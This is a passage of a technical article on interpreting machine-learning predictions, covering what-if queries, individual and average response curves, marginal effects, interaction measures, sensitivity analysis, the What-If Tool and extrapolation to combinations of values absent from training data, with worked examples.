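# Explaining a trained model's predictions and simulating changes to its inputs

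## What a what-if question to a trained model asks

A prediction model is a rule that turns a description of something into a guess about it. Banks use such models to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. The description is a list of values, one for each *attribute* (also called a feature or variable), such as income, savings, age or number of open loans. A full set of values is a *case*. A learning algorithm builds the rule from *training data*, which consists of past cases with known outcomes. It searches for a rule that predicts those outcomes well and should also do well on cases outside the data. After training, the rule stays fixed. It is then a function, called the *prediction function* f, that maps a case x to a prediction f(x).

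Often f(x) is a score, which a *decision threshold* converts into a decision. The bank approves applicants whose score reaches some cut-off and declines the rest. It usually picks the cut-off separately and can change it without changing f. So an altered case can get a very different score but the same decision, or the opposite decision after only a small change in score.

Explaining a prediction means finding out why the model made it, such as why an applicant scored so low, while simulating a change means finding out what the model would predict if, for example, her income were higher. The two overlap heavily because many explanations are summaries of simulated changes.

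### Querying a model that nobody can read

Some prediction functions are short enough to read. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) follows a fictional researcher who wants to predict the mathematics grades of pupils in Portugal, on a scale from 0 to 20. Her first model is a straight line with one attribute, the grade in Portuguese. It predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a pupil with an average Portuguese grade, and adds 0.77 for each further point in Portuguese. The formula shows how a change in the input changes the prediction. She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available attributes. The mean squared error on pupils held back from training drops from 16.0 to 8.9, but no weight in the network can be interpreted the way the 0.77 can. A high value of one weight might raise the prediction, lower it or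 have no effect, depending on all the other weights.

Researchers call such a model a *black box* because its inputs and outputs are visible but the mapping between them is unknown or too complicated to follow. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that a model's opacity depends on who is trying to understand it. A developer, a doctor and a patient may each fail to understand the same model for different reasons, and a model that is clear to the developer may still be a black box to the patient.

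Even a black-box model returns an output for any case in the right format, whether or not the case describes a real person. Anyone who can run the model can therefore make a *what-if query*, which applies the unchanged model to a copy of a case with one or more attribute values altered. The query requires no access to the weights and no theory of how the attributes influence one another in life. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a family of "model-agnostic" methods works by altering inputs and observing outputs, and that the same code serves a regression, a forest of decision trees or a neural network. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) explains that choosing an input freely is a kind of intervention, but one on the model, and that it relies on no specific causal knowledge. The practical limit is access,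 since an applicant usually cannot query a bank's model unless the bank builds a tool for the purpose.

In *PRAXA*, Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141 publications on what-if analysis from research on visualization and human-computer interaction. In 49.25% of the works they analysed, users changed input values and watched what happened to the output. People did this for quite different purposes, sometimes to debug a model and sometimes to judge what an intervention would achieve, although the steps and the resulting number are the same in both cases.

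### Three questions in one sentence

"What if her income were higher?" can stand for any of these:

1. **The model question.** What would this fixed model output for a case that is the same as hers except for a higher income?
2. **The world question.** What would happen to her if she actually earned more?
3. **The data question.** What regularity connecting income and repayment did training pick up?

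Padmanabhan and colleagues recount a medical example, from 2015 work by Caruana and colleagues, in which the three questions have very different answers. A model of patients' risk of complications had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Deleting asthma from such a patient's record and rerunning the model raises the predicted risk. That is the correct answer to the model question, but it would be an absurd answer to the world question, since asthma does not protect anyone from complications. The answer to the data question is that hospitals typically treat asthma patients aggressively, so the patients in the records did well, and the model had no information about their care.

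Running the model answers the model question exactly, because the query evaluates f rather than estimating it. This holds if the model always gives the same output for the same input, as most models of tabular data do. The answers apply only to that version of the model, so if the bank retrains it next month, they will describe the old function.

A what-if question has an exact answer only once it is stated in full. Gathani and colleagues observe that in many what-if systems, attributes can be calculated from other attributes. Suppose a bank's model takes both income and the ratio of debt to income. Someone who raises the income has to decide whether the ratio changes too. Either choice is a legitimate query with its own exact answer, and the two answers may well differ.

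The world question is about a causal effect, and f alone cannot settle it, partly because attributes tend to change together. A woman who earns more may also save more, borrow more, or change jobs, so the application the bank would see next year would generally differ from her present one in more than income. With loans, the model also affects the world, because its output decides who gets the money. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* gives the example of a hypothetical applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with a salary £5,000 higher and two pets. If the model works that way, getting pets may well help her get approved, but it would not make her more likely to repay. "What would happen to her" therefore covers at least two outcomes, approval and repayment, and the model decides only approval.

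This gap remains even when a model is perfectly accurate. The same work describes a model whose predicted stroke risks match the true probabilities exactly, and still warns against making health decisions based on how its output varies with exercise or body mass, because the model was trained to predict risk rather than the effects of changing those attributes. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the change in a prediction when one attribute changes is an association, which can be read as a sign of cause only under further conditions.

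The data question is the easiest of the three to overlook. It is also about the world, but it concerns how attributes and outcomes occur together, not what would follow from changing one of them. Freiesleben and colleagues explain that the best possible predictor depends on how training penalizes errors. If the penalty is squared error, that predictor returns the average outcome among all cases with the given attribute values, and if the penalty is the number of wrong classifications, it returns the most probable class. A well-trained model approximates the best possible predictor, so studying the model can reveal something about the population that supplied the data.

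It takes more than a single query, however. The fictional researcher wants to know how mathematics grades relate to Portuguese grades. Write Y for the mathematics grade, P for the Portuguese grade and X for all of a pupil's attributes together. For the best possible predictor under squared error,

E(Y | P = p) = E( f(X) | P = p ).

The left side is the average mathematics grade of pupils whose Portuguese grade is p. The right side is the average *prediction* for those same pupils, given their actual ages, parents' schooling and other inputs. A what-if query instead takes one pupil, sets P to p and keeps the other inputs fixed. If pupils who are good at Portuguese also tend to have better-educated parents, the average on the right reflects that difference, but the query does not.

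Unlike the answer to the model question, the answer to the data question also contains error, because her trained network only approximates the best predictor and she has a limited number of pupils to average over. When Freiesleben and colleagues calculated the uncertainty, the estimated relationship looked reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but could be far off outside that range. Most of the uncertainty came from the model rather than the averaging.

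A model can also use an attribute that has no relationship with the outcome. Afroogh and colleagues describe how this might happen with age in a model of loan default. In their example, age does not predict default, but it distorts other attributes that do, and the model uses age to subtract the distortion. Queries would correctly show that the output depends on age, but it would be wrong to conclude that older and younger applicants default at different rates.

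Sometimes a model learns a pattern that is real in the data but useless outside it. Christoph Molnar (2025), in the *Introduction* to a textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists several such models, including a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background and a whale detector that relied on artifacts in the audio files. None of these flaws lowered the models' scores on test data. A scientist can't learn about whales from such a detector, but an engineer checking it needs to find the artifact. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the auditor, who distrusts the model and checks it against what she already knows, from the scientist, who wants to learn from the model and should do so only after several rounds of auditing.

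People confuse questions about the model with questions about the world partly because of the vocabulary. Afroogh and colleagues complain that words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" can lead people to mistake a description of a model for a claim about the world. "What-if" is also ambiguous. Gathani and colleagues use it for changing an input and running a model again. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) reserves it for changes that pass from one variable to the next through a causal model, and says purely predictive models are no use for what-if scenarios. That is fair if the question is about the world, but false if it is about the model, because running a predictive model on changed inputs shows what it would predict.

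### Three kinds of answer

Methods for explaining and simulating predictions produce three main kinds of output. A *response curve* shows how the prediction for one case changes as one attribute moves through its range and the rest stay fixed. A *contribution* is the share of one prediction that a method assigns to one attribute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats dividing a single prediction in this way as a narrower problem than explanation in general. A *counterfactual explanation* is a version of the original case, changed as little as possible, for which the same model gives a different decision.

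Most of the methods in use today are fairly recent. Friedman introduced partial dependence, the average of many cases' response curves, in 2001. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014; first circulated in 2013) plotted the individual curves that the average hides. Štrumbelj and Kononenko were already using a rule from game theory to divide predictions into contributions in 2011, but the methods that became popular came later: LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Also in 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions.

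### A small model to calculate with

Real models are too large to work through by hand, so it helps to have one that fits on a line. Goldstein and colleagues supply most of it. They simulated data with three attributes, each drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and an outcome

Y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2 (this last term only when x3 is at least 0) + random noise.

They drew 1,000 cases and trained a model on them, an ensemble of decision trees built by gradient boosting, which came out close to this formula without matching it exactly. For calculation by hand it is simpler to drop the noise and the training and let the formula itself be the prediction function. When x3 is at least 0, the −5 and the +10 combine to +5. So:

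| Condition | Score f(x) |
| --- | --- |
| x3 ≥ 0 | 0.2·x1 + 5·x2 |
| x3 < 0 | 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 |

Add a threshold, which the original simulation lacks: the model approves a case if its score is at least 1 and declines it otherwise.

The attribute x3 affects the score only by determining whether a higher x2 raises or lowers it. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of changing one attribute depends on the value of another. An *additive* model has no interactions because it sums a separate function of each attribute, so this model is not additive.

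The three attributes have no meaning outside the formula. They don't describe a real applicant whose circumstances could change, so calculations with this model answer only the model question. This makes the model a clean test of the methods, because anyone can check a method's results for f against the two lines in the table.

One case will serve as the starting point. Case A has x1 = 0, x2 = −0.4 and x3 = 0.5. Since 0.5 is at least 0, the upper line applies:

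f(A) = 0.2 · 0 + 5 · (−0.4) = 0 − 2 = −2.

The score is 3 short of the threshold, and the model declines Case A.

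## Response curves for one case and for many

A single what-if query returns one score. If Case A's x2 rises from −0.4 to −0.3, its score rises from −2 to 5 · (−0.3) = −1.5, and the model still declines it. This result doesn't show what would happen if x2 rose further or fell. Repeating the query for many values of x2 and plotting the scores gives a response curve.

### One curve for one case

The procedure works for any model that someone can run:

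1. Pick a case and an attribute.
2. Choose a grid of values for that attribute.
3. Make one copy of the case per grid value, and write that value into the copy. Leave every other attribute alone.
4. Run the model on all the copies.
5. Plot the predictions against the grid values and join the points.

Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, write the result for case i and attribute j as

curve(v) = f(v, the other attribute values of case i),

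where v runs from the lowest to the highest observed value of the attribute. The literature has several names for this one object. Biecek (2018), in *DALEX*, a software package for explaining models, calls it a ceteris paribus plot, after the Latin for "other things being equal". Goldstein and colleagues call it an individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve.

Goldstein and colleagues compute each curve on a grid of the input values that occur in the training data. With 1,000 cases, each curve has up to 1,000 points, so drawing a curve for every case takes up to a million predictions. A coarser grid needs fewer predictions but can miss a narrow dip or spike.

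Case A has three curves, one per attribute:

| Attribute moved | Score along the curve | Range of scores | Model approves if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | −2 + 0.2·x1 | −2.2 to −1.8 | never |
| x2 | 5·x2 | −5 to 5 | x2 is at least 0.2 |
| x3 | −2 if x3 ≥ 0, otherwise 2 | −2 or 2 | x3 is below 0 |

So changing x2 or x3 alone could get Case A approved, but no value of x1 would. Biecek compares the curves of all attributes on one chart, rescaling the horizontal axis by rank so that attributes in different units, such as square metres and years, can share it. In his example of a model that predicts apartment prices, floor area affects the prediction for one apartment the most, and small changes in the year of construction don't affect it.

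### Steps and slopes

People often want one number instead of a curve. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend the plain difference

f(x with attribute j raised by h) − f(x),

which they call a *forward marginal effect*. It is the vertical distance between two points on the case's response curve. For Case A, x2 and h = 0.1, it is −1.5 − (−2) = +0.5.

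Statisticians have more often used the derivative, which is the slope of the curve at the case's present value. It is the limit of that difference divided by h as h shrinks to zero. Case A's slope for x2 is 5, and multiplying it by a step of 0.1 gives 0.5, the same as the difference, because this curve is a straight line. On a bent curve, the two results differ. People often read a derivative as "one unit more of this changes the prediction by that much", which means following the tangent for a whole unit even when the curve bends away from it. Scholbeck and colleagues plot an example in which the resulting error is almost as large as the true change in prediction.

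Derivatives are especially uninformative for tree ensembles, which are among the most common models of tabular data. A decision tree assigns each case to a leaf through a series of comparisons, such as whether income exceeds 30,000, and gives every case in that leaf the same number. An ensemble adds or averages the numbers from many trees. Its prediction therefore stays constant while an attribute moves between two split values, then jumps when the attribute crosses one. The derivative is zero on the flat stretches, where nearly all cases lie, and doesn't exist at the jumps, so judging attributes by their derivatives would suggest that none of them matters.

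Case A's curve for x3 has the same shape. Its derivative at x3 = 0.5 is zero, yet lowering x3 by 0.6 raises the score from −2 to 2. Scholbeck and colleagues give a similar example, a single tree trained on data in which the outcome depends on the square of one attribute. When that attribute is −2.5, the tree's derivative is zero, but a step of 1 crosses a split and changes the prediction. They conclude that analysts should stop using derivatives for this purpose, which seems right for trees.

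A drawback of finite steps is that the result depends on the step size h. Lowering x3 by 0.4 doesn't change Case A's score, but lowering it by 0.6 changes the score by 4. Scholbeck and colleagues say that the question and the units should determine h. For the effect of one kilogram of body weight, h is 1 if the data record kilograms and 1,000 if they record grams. If there is no obvious choice, one standard deviation of the attribute is common. A large step can also move the case into a region without training data, where the prediction may be worthless.

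The difference also leaves out everything between its two endpoints, so Scholbeck and colleagues add a measure of how straight the path is. They draw a line between the endpoints and add up the squared gaps between that line and the prediction function along the way. Then they compare this total with the squared gaps between the prediction function and its own mean, as R² does for a regression. A straight path scores 1. If x3 moves from 0.5 to −0.5 in Case A, the squared gaps from the line come to 4/3 and those from the mean to 4, so the measure is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. That is fairly high for a path that is only a jump, so an analyst moving only one attribute should probably look at the curve as well.

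### The average over many cases

A bank with 100,000 applicants can't look at 100,000 curves per attribute. Friedman's partial dependence replaces them with their average. Let v be a value of the attribute of interest and let C stand for all the other attributes. The partial dependence at v is

PD(v) = E[ f(v, X_C) ],

where the expectation runs over the values of the other attributes as they occur in the population. Since nobody knows that population exactly, the estimate uses the N cases in the data:

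estimated PD(v) = (1/N) · Σ f(v, x_C of case i), summed over i = 1, …, N.

To compute partial dependence, for each value v we set the input to v in every case, run the model on all of them, and average the predictions. The result is the mean height of the N response curves at v. The average in the previous section included only the pupils whose Portuguese grade really was p, whereas partial dependence assigns v to every case, including those that never had that value and perhaps never could.

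For x2 in the small model, the average comes out like this. The attribute x1 is as often negative as positive, so its term averages to zero. Half of the cases have x3 ≥ 0 and a curve with slope +5, and the other half have a curve with slope −5. Hence

PD(x2) = ½ · 5·x2 + ½ · (−5·x2) = 0

for every value of x2. The partial dependence is a flat line, although changing x2 can move any single score by as much as 10 points. Goldstein and colleagues got nearly the same flat line from their boosted trees, and they call the conclusion that x2 has no meaningful association with the outcome "plainly wrong".

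The partial dependence of x3 is also flat, because at any value of x3 the cases with positive and negative x2 cancel. Only the partial dependence of x1 varies, rising from −0.2 to 0.2, so an analyst who saw only these three plots would conclude that the least influential attribute is the only one that matters. The partial dependence of x2 is exactly flat only if half the cases in the data have x3 ≥ 0. If 520 of 1,000 cases do, the estimated slope for x2 is 0.52 · 5 − 0.48 · 5 = 0.2, the same as for x1, although the slope for each individual case is either 5 or −5.

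Averaging the forward marginal effects has the same defect. A step of 0.1 in x2 raises half of the scores by 0.5 and lowers the other half by 0.5, so the mean change is zero. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that such cancellation can falsely suggest that an attribute has no influence. Goldstein and colleagues point out that Friedman, who introduced partial dependence, recommended it for attributes whose effect does not depend too strongly on the others. However, the plot does not show whether an attribute meets that condition.

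### Parallel curves

Drawing the individual curves behind the average does give that hint, and the algebra is short. Suppose attribute j does not interact with the rest. Then the prediction function splits into two parts,

f(x) = g(x_j) + h(x_C),

and at any value v the curves of two cases differ by h(x_C of the first) − h(x_C of the second). The value v has dropped out, so the gap is the same all along the range and the curves are parallel. The reverse also holds. If moving attribute j from a reference value to v changes the prediction by the same amount for every possible case, call that amount g(v). The prediction for any case is then its prediction at the reference value plus g(v), which is the same split again. Checking a sample of cases can't quite establish this, since a case that nobody plotted might have a different curve.

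In the small model, the curves for x1 are parallel lines with slope 0.2, and those for x2 form an X. Real plots are usually harder to read because the curves start at different heights and overlap. Goldstein and colleagues propose two variants of the plot.

A *centred* curve is the original curve minus its value at a reference point, usually the attribute's lowest value, so that all curves start from zero. With x2 centred at −1, Case A's curve becomes 5·x2 + 5 and rises from 0 to 10, while the curve for a case with x3 < 0 becomes −5·x2 − 5 and falls from 0 to −10. If an attribute has no interactions, its centred curves are identical.

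A *derivative* curve plots the slope of a response curve at each value of the attribute. Without interactions, the slope is g′(v) for every case, so the plot shows a single line. For tree ensembles, Goldstein and colleagues smooth each response curve first, for the reason given above. The spread of the slopes at each value shows where in its range an attribute interacts with others. In their trained model, the slopes for x3 differ between cases only where x3 is between about −0.025 and 0.025, close to the point where the formula switches from one line to the other.

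Both variants were useful on the Boston housing data, where the task is to predict a district's median home price. The average curve for the age of the homes is nearly flat. The individual curves have slopes of about zero up to an age value of 60, but above that some rise and others fall. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggests that predicted prices rise with age in districts whose homes have many rooms and fall with age where homes have few.

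Whether response curves are parallel depends on the scale of the output. A logistic regression adds up its terms in log-odds and then converts the sum into a probability. Scholbeck and colleagues note that even a linear term then has an effect that varies from case to case. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds raises a person's predicted probability from 50% to 73%, but raises a prediction of 98.2% only to 99.3%. The curves are parallel in log-odds but not in probability, so whether the model has interactions depends on which scale is used.

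### Patients and wines

Cancellation also happens in real data. Goldstein and colleagues studied 156 patients from a clinical trial for depression who had received either the antidepressant paroxetine or cognitive therapy, a kind of one-to-one counselling. The outcome was each patient's score after 15 weeks on the Hamilton scale, where a lower score means less depression. The usual linear analysis had found no significant difference between the two treatments. Goldstein and colleagues trained a sum of many small trees on the treatment and 37 other attributes, then drew every patient's response curve for the treatment. Each curve has only two points, one per treatment.

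The average curve was flat, in line with the linear analysis, but the individual curves crossed. With the curves centred at cognitive therapy, the predicted difference from switching a patient to paroxetine ranged from −3 to +3 points. Goldstein and colleagues consider this range highly clinically significant, and it covers almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better results on cognitive therapy for married patients and on paroxetine for unmarried ones.

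These patterns describe the model but might not hold for patients. A flexible algorithm can find interactions in noise, and this one explained about 40% of the variation when measured on its own training data. Goldstein and colleagues checked the patterns with a visual test that resembles a police line-up. They fitted a version of the model in which treatment could not interact with anything, then added its errors, with their signs shuffled at random, to its predictions. This gave them artificial outcomes with no treatment interaction. They trained the original algorithm on these outcomes and drew the curves, so any crossing had to come from noise or from the algorithm. They made 19 of these plots and put the real one among them. Someone guessing at random would pick out the real plot one time in 20.

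For the depression data, the real plot stood out clearly, which is decent evidence that treatment interacts with another variable. The test does not show that this variable is marriage. Since no patient had both treatments, nobody observed the difference between them for any individual.

The wine data gave a weaker result. A small neural network used 11 chemical measurements to predict the median score that three blind tasters gave each of 5,000 Portuguese white wines. On average, the predicted score rose linearly with pH, and predictions for high-alcohol wines followed this trend. For many low-alcohol wines, the prediction first fell as pH rose and later turned upwards, but the data contained no such wines in the pH range where the upturn occurred. Moving pH from its minimum to its maximum changed predictions by roughly 40% of the range of scores. The average curve therefore described the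 network's predictions for low-alcohol wines poorly. In the line-up, however, viewers could easily have confused the real plot with one of the artificial ones, and Goldstein and colleagues conclude that there is only modest evidence of an interaction beyond what such a network might produce anyway. The individual curves are still better than the average for predicting this network's output, but they are much weaker evidence about wine itself.

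### How little single changes cover

Each curve so far shows the effect of varying one attribute while holding the rest fixed. Researchers who study complex simulations of climate, energy or the economy have long argued about this practice. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) gave a geometric proof of how inefficient it is.

If every attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible cases fill a square for two attributes, a cube for three and a hypercube for more. Changing one attribute of the case at the centre moves it by at most ½, so it stays inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two attributes, this ball is a disk that fills π/4 of the square, or 79%. The ball fills 52% of the cube with three attributes and about 0.25% with ten. American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* explains that the share falls because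 the ball leaves the corners of the cube empty, and the number of corners grows with each added dimension.

Even the 0.25% figure overstates how much single changes can reach. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) points out that they reach only a cross of straight lines through the starting point, which doesn't fill the ball. For a case away from the centre, such as Case A, a line can extend outside the ball, but single changes still reach only points on the lines. With ten attributes and ten grid values for each, changing one at a time reaches 91 of the ten billion combinations.

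A cross would be enough if the model were additive, because the curves of one case would then determine the prediction for every other case by simple addition. With interactions, addition fails, and it can fail badly:

| Change to Case A | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | −2 | decline |
| x2 from −0.4 to 0.4 | 2 | approve |
| x3 from 0.5 to −0.5 | 2 | approve |
| both | −2 | decline |

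Each change alone raises the score by 4. Together they leave it unchanged, but someone who had seen only the separate curves would have expected 6.

Changing one input at a time is still popular. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited articles from 2012 to 2017 on mathematical models in 19 fields, and 42% of the sensitivity analyses they could classify used this approach. They see several reasons for its popularity. One sensible reason is that if only one input changes, any change in the output must come from that input.

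The objection doesn't matter to an applicant who asks about one specific change to her own case, because she gets an exact answer. It matters when an analyst uses a handful of curves around one case to describe the model in general. Curves for many different cases are less open to the objection, because each has its own starting point. Saltelli and colleagues themselves count methods that take single steps from many locations as global.

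### Looking at several attributes together

The simplest remedy is to vary two attributes at once over a grid and plot the average prediction as a heat map or surface. For x2 and x3 in the small model, this surface is 5·x2 on one side of x3 = 0 and −5·x2 on the other, so the interaction that vanished from both single plots is visible. The number of predictions grows quickly, since ten attributes have 45 pairs and a 20-by-20 grid needs 400 predictions per case for each pair. These plots can't show a third attribute, but a forward marginal effect can change any number of attributes together and return one number, which is 0 for the two changes in the table above.

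To decide which pairs deserve a plot, analysts can calculate how strongly each pair interacts. Asashiba and colleagues set out the best-known measure, the H-statistic of Friedman and Popescu. First shift every partial dependence so that its mean is zero. Write PD_j and PD_k for the shifted single curves and PD_jk for the shifted surface. What the surface contains beyond the two curves is

I_jk = PD_jk − PD_j − PD_k,

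and the statistic is the share of the surface's variation that this remainder accounts for:

H² = Σ (I_jk)² / Σ (PD_jk)², with both sums over the cases in the data.

For x2 and x3, both single curves are zero, so subtracting them leaves the whole surface and H² = 1. For x1 and x2, the surface is 0.2·x1, so subtracting the single curves leaves nothing and H² = 0.

H² is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large an interaction is. If the coefficients +5 and −5 were +0.005 and −0.005, H² for x2 and x3 would still be 1. H² for a pair of attributes is also computed from averages over the other attributes, which can hide interactions among three. Suppose the sign of x2's slope depended on x1 as well as x3, and flipped whenever either of them changed sign. Then the averaged surface for x2 and x3 would be flat, and only a plot or a measure for three attributes would reveal the pattern.

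Saltelli and colleagues prefer measures that vary all the inputs together and divide up the variance of the output. The share due to one input alone is calculated by averaging the output at each of its values, taking the variance of those averages, and dividing it by the total variance. In the small model, x1 has a share of about 0.16%, and x2 and x3 have none. The remaining 99.84% comes from the interaction between x2 and x3. The single-input shares add up to far less than 100%, which indicates an interaction that the flat plots did not show.

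The third remedy is to average only over cases that behave alike. Goldstein and colleagues mention software that sorts response curves into clusters. Scholbeck and colleagues calculate the forward marginal effect of every case, then train a small decision tree to predict this effect from the attributes. Each leaf is a group of cases with similar effects, defined by a rule on the attributes. For a step of 0.1 in x2, such a tree should split at x3 = 0 and report +0.5 for one group and −0.5 for the other, with no variation within either group. These two numbers replace a thousand curves or a single misleading average of zero. With real data, effects will vary more within each group, so it makes sense to report the spread next to the group's average.

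### Tools that run the queries

An analyst can do all of this in a few lines of code, but the code has to fit the model, and many people with questions about a model don't program. Interactive tools let users run the same queries through a graphical interface. Prospector, an early one, displays partial dependence and lets the user open a single case, change its values and see the new prediction.

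Google released the better-known What-If Tool in September 2018. Before then, probing a model often meant writing one-off code for each analysis, according to Google AI's *The What-If Tool* (2018). As Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues describe in *The What-If Tool* (2019), the user loads a model and a sample of data, and each case appears as a dot. The user clicks on a dot to see its attribute values, edits one and runs the model again. The tool then shows the new score and the size and direction of the change.

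In one example, a neural network estimates from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person, the user changes capital gains from 3,411 to 20,000, and the score rises from 0.336 to 0.991, which reverses the decision. The response curve shows what this single change does not, that small gains go with a lower score than either large gains or none. By default, the tool calculates the score at ten equally spaced points between the lowest and highest observed values. Capital gains in these data go up to about 100,000, so neighbouring points are some 11,000 apart, and the curve could miss a dip between the first two. Users who suspect this can set a narrower range by hand.

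Wexler and colleagues depart from the usual terms by calling the curve for a single case a partial dependence plot and the average a global partial dependence plot. The distinction between single-case and average curves was important in one of their case studies. A researcher at a large technology company examined a model that was already in use and found that the curve for one attribute was flat in every case tried, though the researcher had expected the attribute to matter a good deal. A flat average could have resulted from effects that cancelled out across cases, but flat curves for case after case suggested that the model was ignoring the attribute. The cause was a bug that kept the attribute's values from reaching the model, and it had gone unnoticed for some time.

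Gathani and colleagues, who included the tool in their review, report that users found constant changes confusing and hard to keep track of.

People can still install the What-If Tool, but active development appears to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the last code change to 11 September 2024 and listed 91 open issues in May 2025, though Google had not formally archived the project. The newest conversation in the official Google Group, *What-If Tool*, is from October 2023. In 2026, TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* still explained how to open the tool, and PyPI's *witwidget* page still offered version 1.8.1 for notebooks.

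More recent tools let people ask questions in ordinary language. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a model that forecasts an office building's electricity use. A user might type, "If indoor temperature increases by 5 degrees, how much will energy consumption change?" A language model receives the question, the conversation so far and a list of 20 available functions, and replies with the name of a function and its input values. Ordinary software then runs the forecasting model and returns the result, so the language model does not estimate the answer itself.

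Translation can therefore introduce a new kind of error. If the language model picks the wrong case or attribute, the user gets an exact answer to the wrong question. To help users catch such mistakes, the assistant states in a sentence what it is about to do. Krjutškov and colleagues tested four inexpensive language models on two overlapping sets of 100 questions each. The best model produced exactly the right function calls for 94% of the questions in one set and 93% in the other. They compare this with 76.8% for TalkToModel, an earlier system with a fixed grammar, but that figure comes from TalkToModel's own evaluation. Two of the four language models scored between 74% and 79%, about the same as TalkToModel. The choice of language model seems to matter at least as much as the design around it.

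They also asked three energy specialists to answer five questions with a conventional dashboard that has sliders for what-if queries, and then five similar questions with the assistant. One question in each set was how a given prediction would change if the indoor temperature were 20 degrees. The specialists got 14 of 15 answers right (93%) with the dashboard and all 15 with the assistant. All three gave the assistant top marks for ease of use and said they would use it again. Because they used the dashboard first, they'd had some practice before using the assistant.

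## Scenarios that combine values never seen together

What-if tools return a prediction for any values the user enters, including combinations that no real case has. This did no harm with the small model, because its attributes are independent, so every combination could turn up in the data. But the attributes of real people depend on one another. If a user lowers a pensioner's age to 10 and holds everything else fixed, the altered case is a retired child. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, along with people who finished high school before they were born. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) adds pregnant men, which an analyst can easily create by varying pregnancy in a model that also uses sex.

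*Off-data scenarios* are combinations of attribute values that never or almost never appear in the training data. Some are impossible, while others are possible but missing from the data, such as an applicant with a high income and no savings at a bank that has never had one. Drawing a response curve generates these scenarios automatically, because the procedure puts every grid value into a copy of the case regardless of the other attributes.

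Training barely constrains the model's output for combinations of values that are absent from the training data. A learning algorithm chooses f by comparing predictions with outcomes only for the cases in that data. Two functions that agree on those cases have the same training error, however much they differ elsewhere. They will also have about the same test error, because test data normally come from the same source. A good test score is therefore no evidence about predictions for the absent combinations.

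### An empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues built a simulation in which this is easy to see. Two attributes run from −1 to 1, and the outcome is

Y = 10·x1² + 1 (the 1 only when x2 is at least 0) + a little random noise.

They sampled 1,000 cases with equal probability from three quadrants of the square: both attributes negative, only x1 positive, or only x2 positive, so no case had both attributes positive. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and plotted the response curves for x1.

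Among cases with positive x2, the data stop at x1 = 0, but the curves keep rising beyond that point, roughly in proportion to x1². This rise happens to match the formula, but nothing in the data supports it. The training cases, the forest and its curves would have been the same if the formula had given −100 everywhere in the empty quadrant.

The rise comes from the way trees divide up the square. At x1 = x2 = 0.9, the formula gives 9.1. If a tree splits on x1 first and isolates the cases with x1 near 0.9, that branch contains only negative values of x2. The tree can't distinguish positive from negative x2 there, so it predicts about 10 · 0.81 = 8.1 for both. If a tree first splits at x2 = 0, the branch with positive x2 contains only negative values of x1. The leaf fitted to cases with x1 just below 0 then covers the whole empty quadrant, so the tree predicts a little over 1. Since x1 accounts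 for nearly all the variation in Y, most trees probably split on x1 first, which would explain the rising curves.

The partial dependence of x1 includes these predictions. At any value of x1 above 0, about a third of the predictions it averages are for points in the empty quadrant.

### How different models extrapolate

Hooker and Mentch studied a simpler case, in which the outcome is x1 plus noise, and x2 has no influence on it but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The 200 training cases lie along the diagonal of a square. For a query in the corner with high x1 and low x2, each tree in the forest returns the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. A leaf is a rectangle, and one that covers this corner has to extend to the diagonal to contain any cases. Some of these leaves contain cases where both attributes are high, and others contain cases where both are low. The forest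 therefore predicts something in between, although x1 is high and the outcome depends only on x1. Someone who changed x2 and saw the prediction change would wrongly conclude that x2 affects the outcome.

Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small neural networks on data of this kind and found that the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the diagonal than near it. They describe the forests' errors as bias and the networks' errors as variance. This matters to an auditor because a network's prediction for inputs unlike its training data may change when the network is retrained.

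Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, shows that a model with a good test score can still produce inaccurate partial dependence curves. He trained a neural network on each of 50 data sets, each with 200 cases close to the line x2 = x1 and an outcome of x1 + x2² plus noise. In cross-validation, the networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variation, where 97.2% is about the best any model could do. Even so, many of the 50 partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use for understanding the true effects.

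Kernel machines, such as support vector machines and Gaussian processes, base a prediction on how similar the query is to each training case:

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ · k(x, case i),

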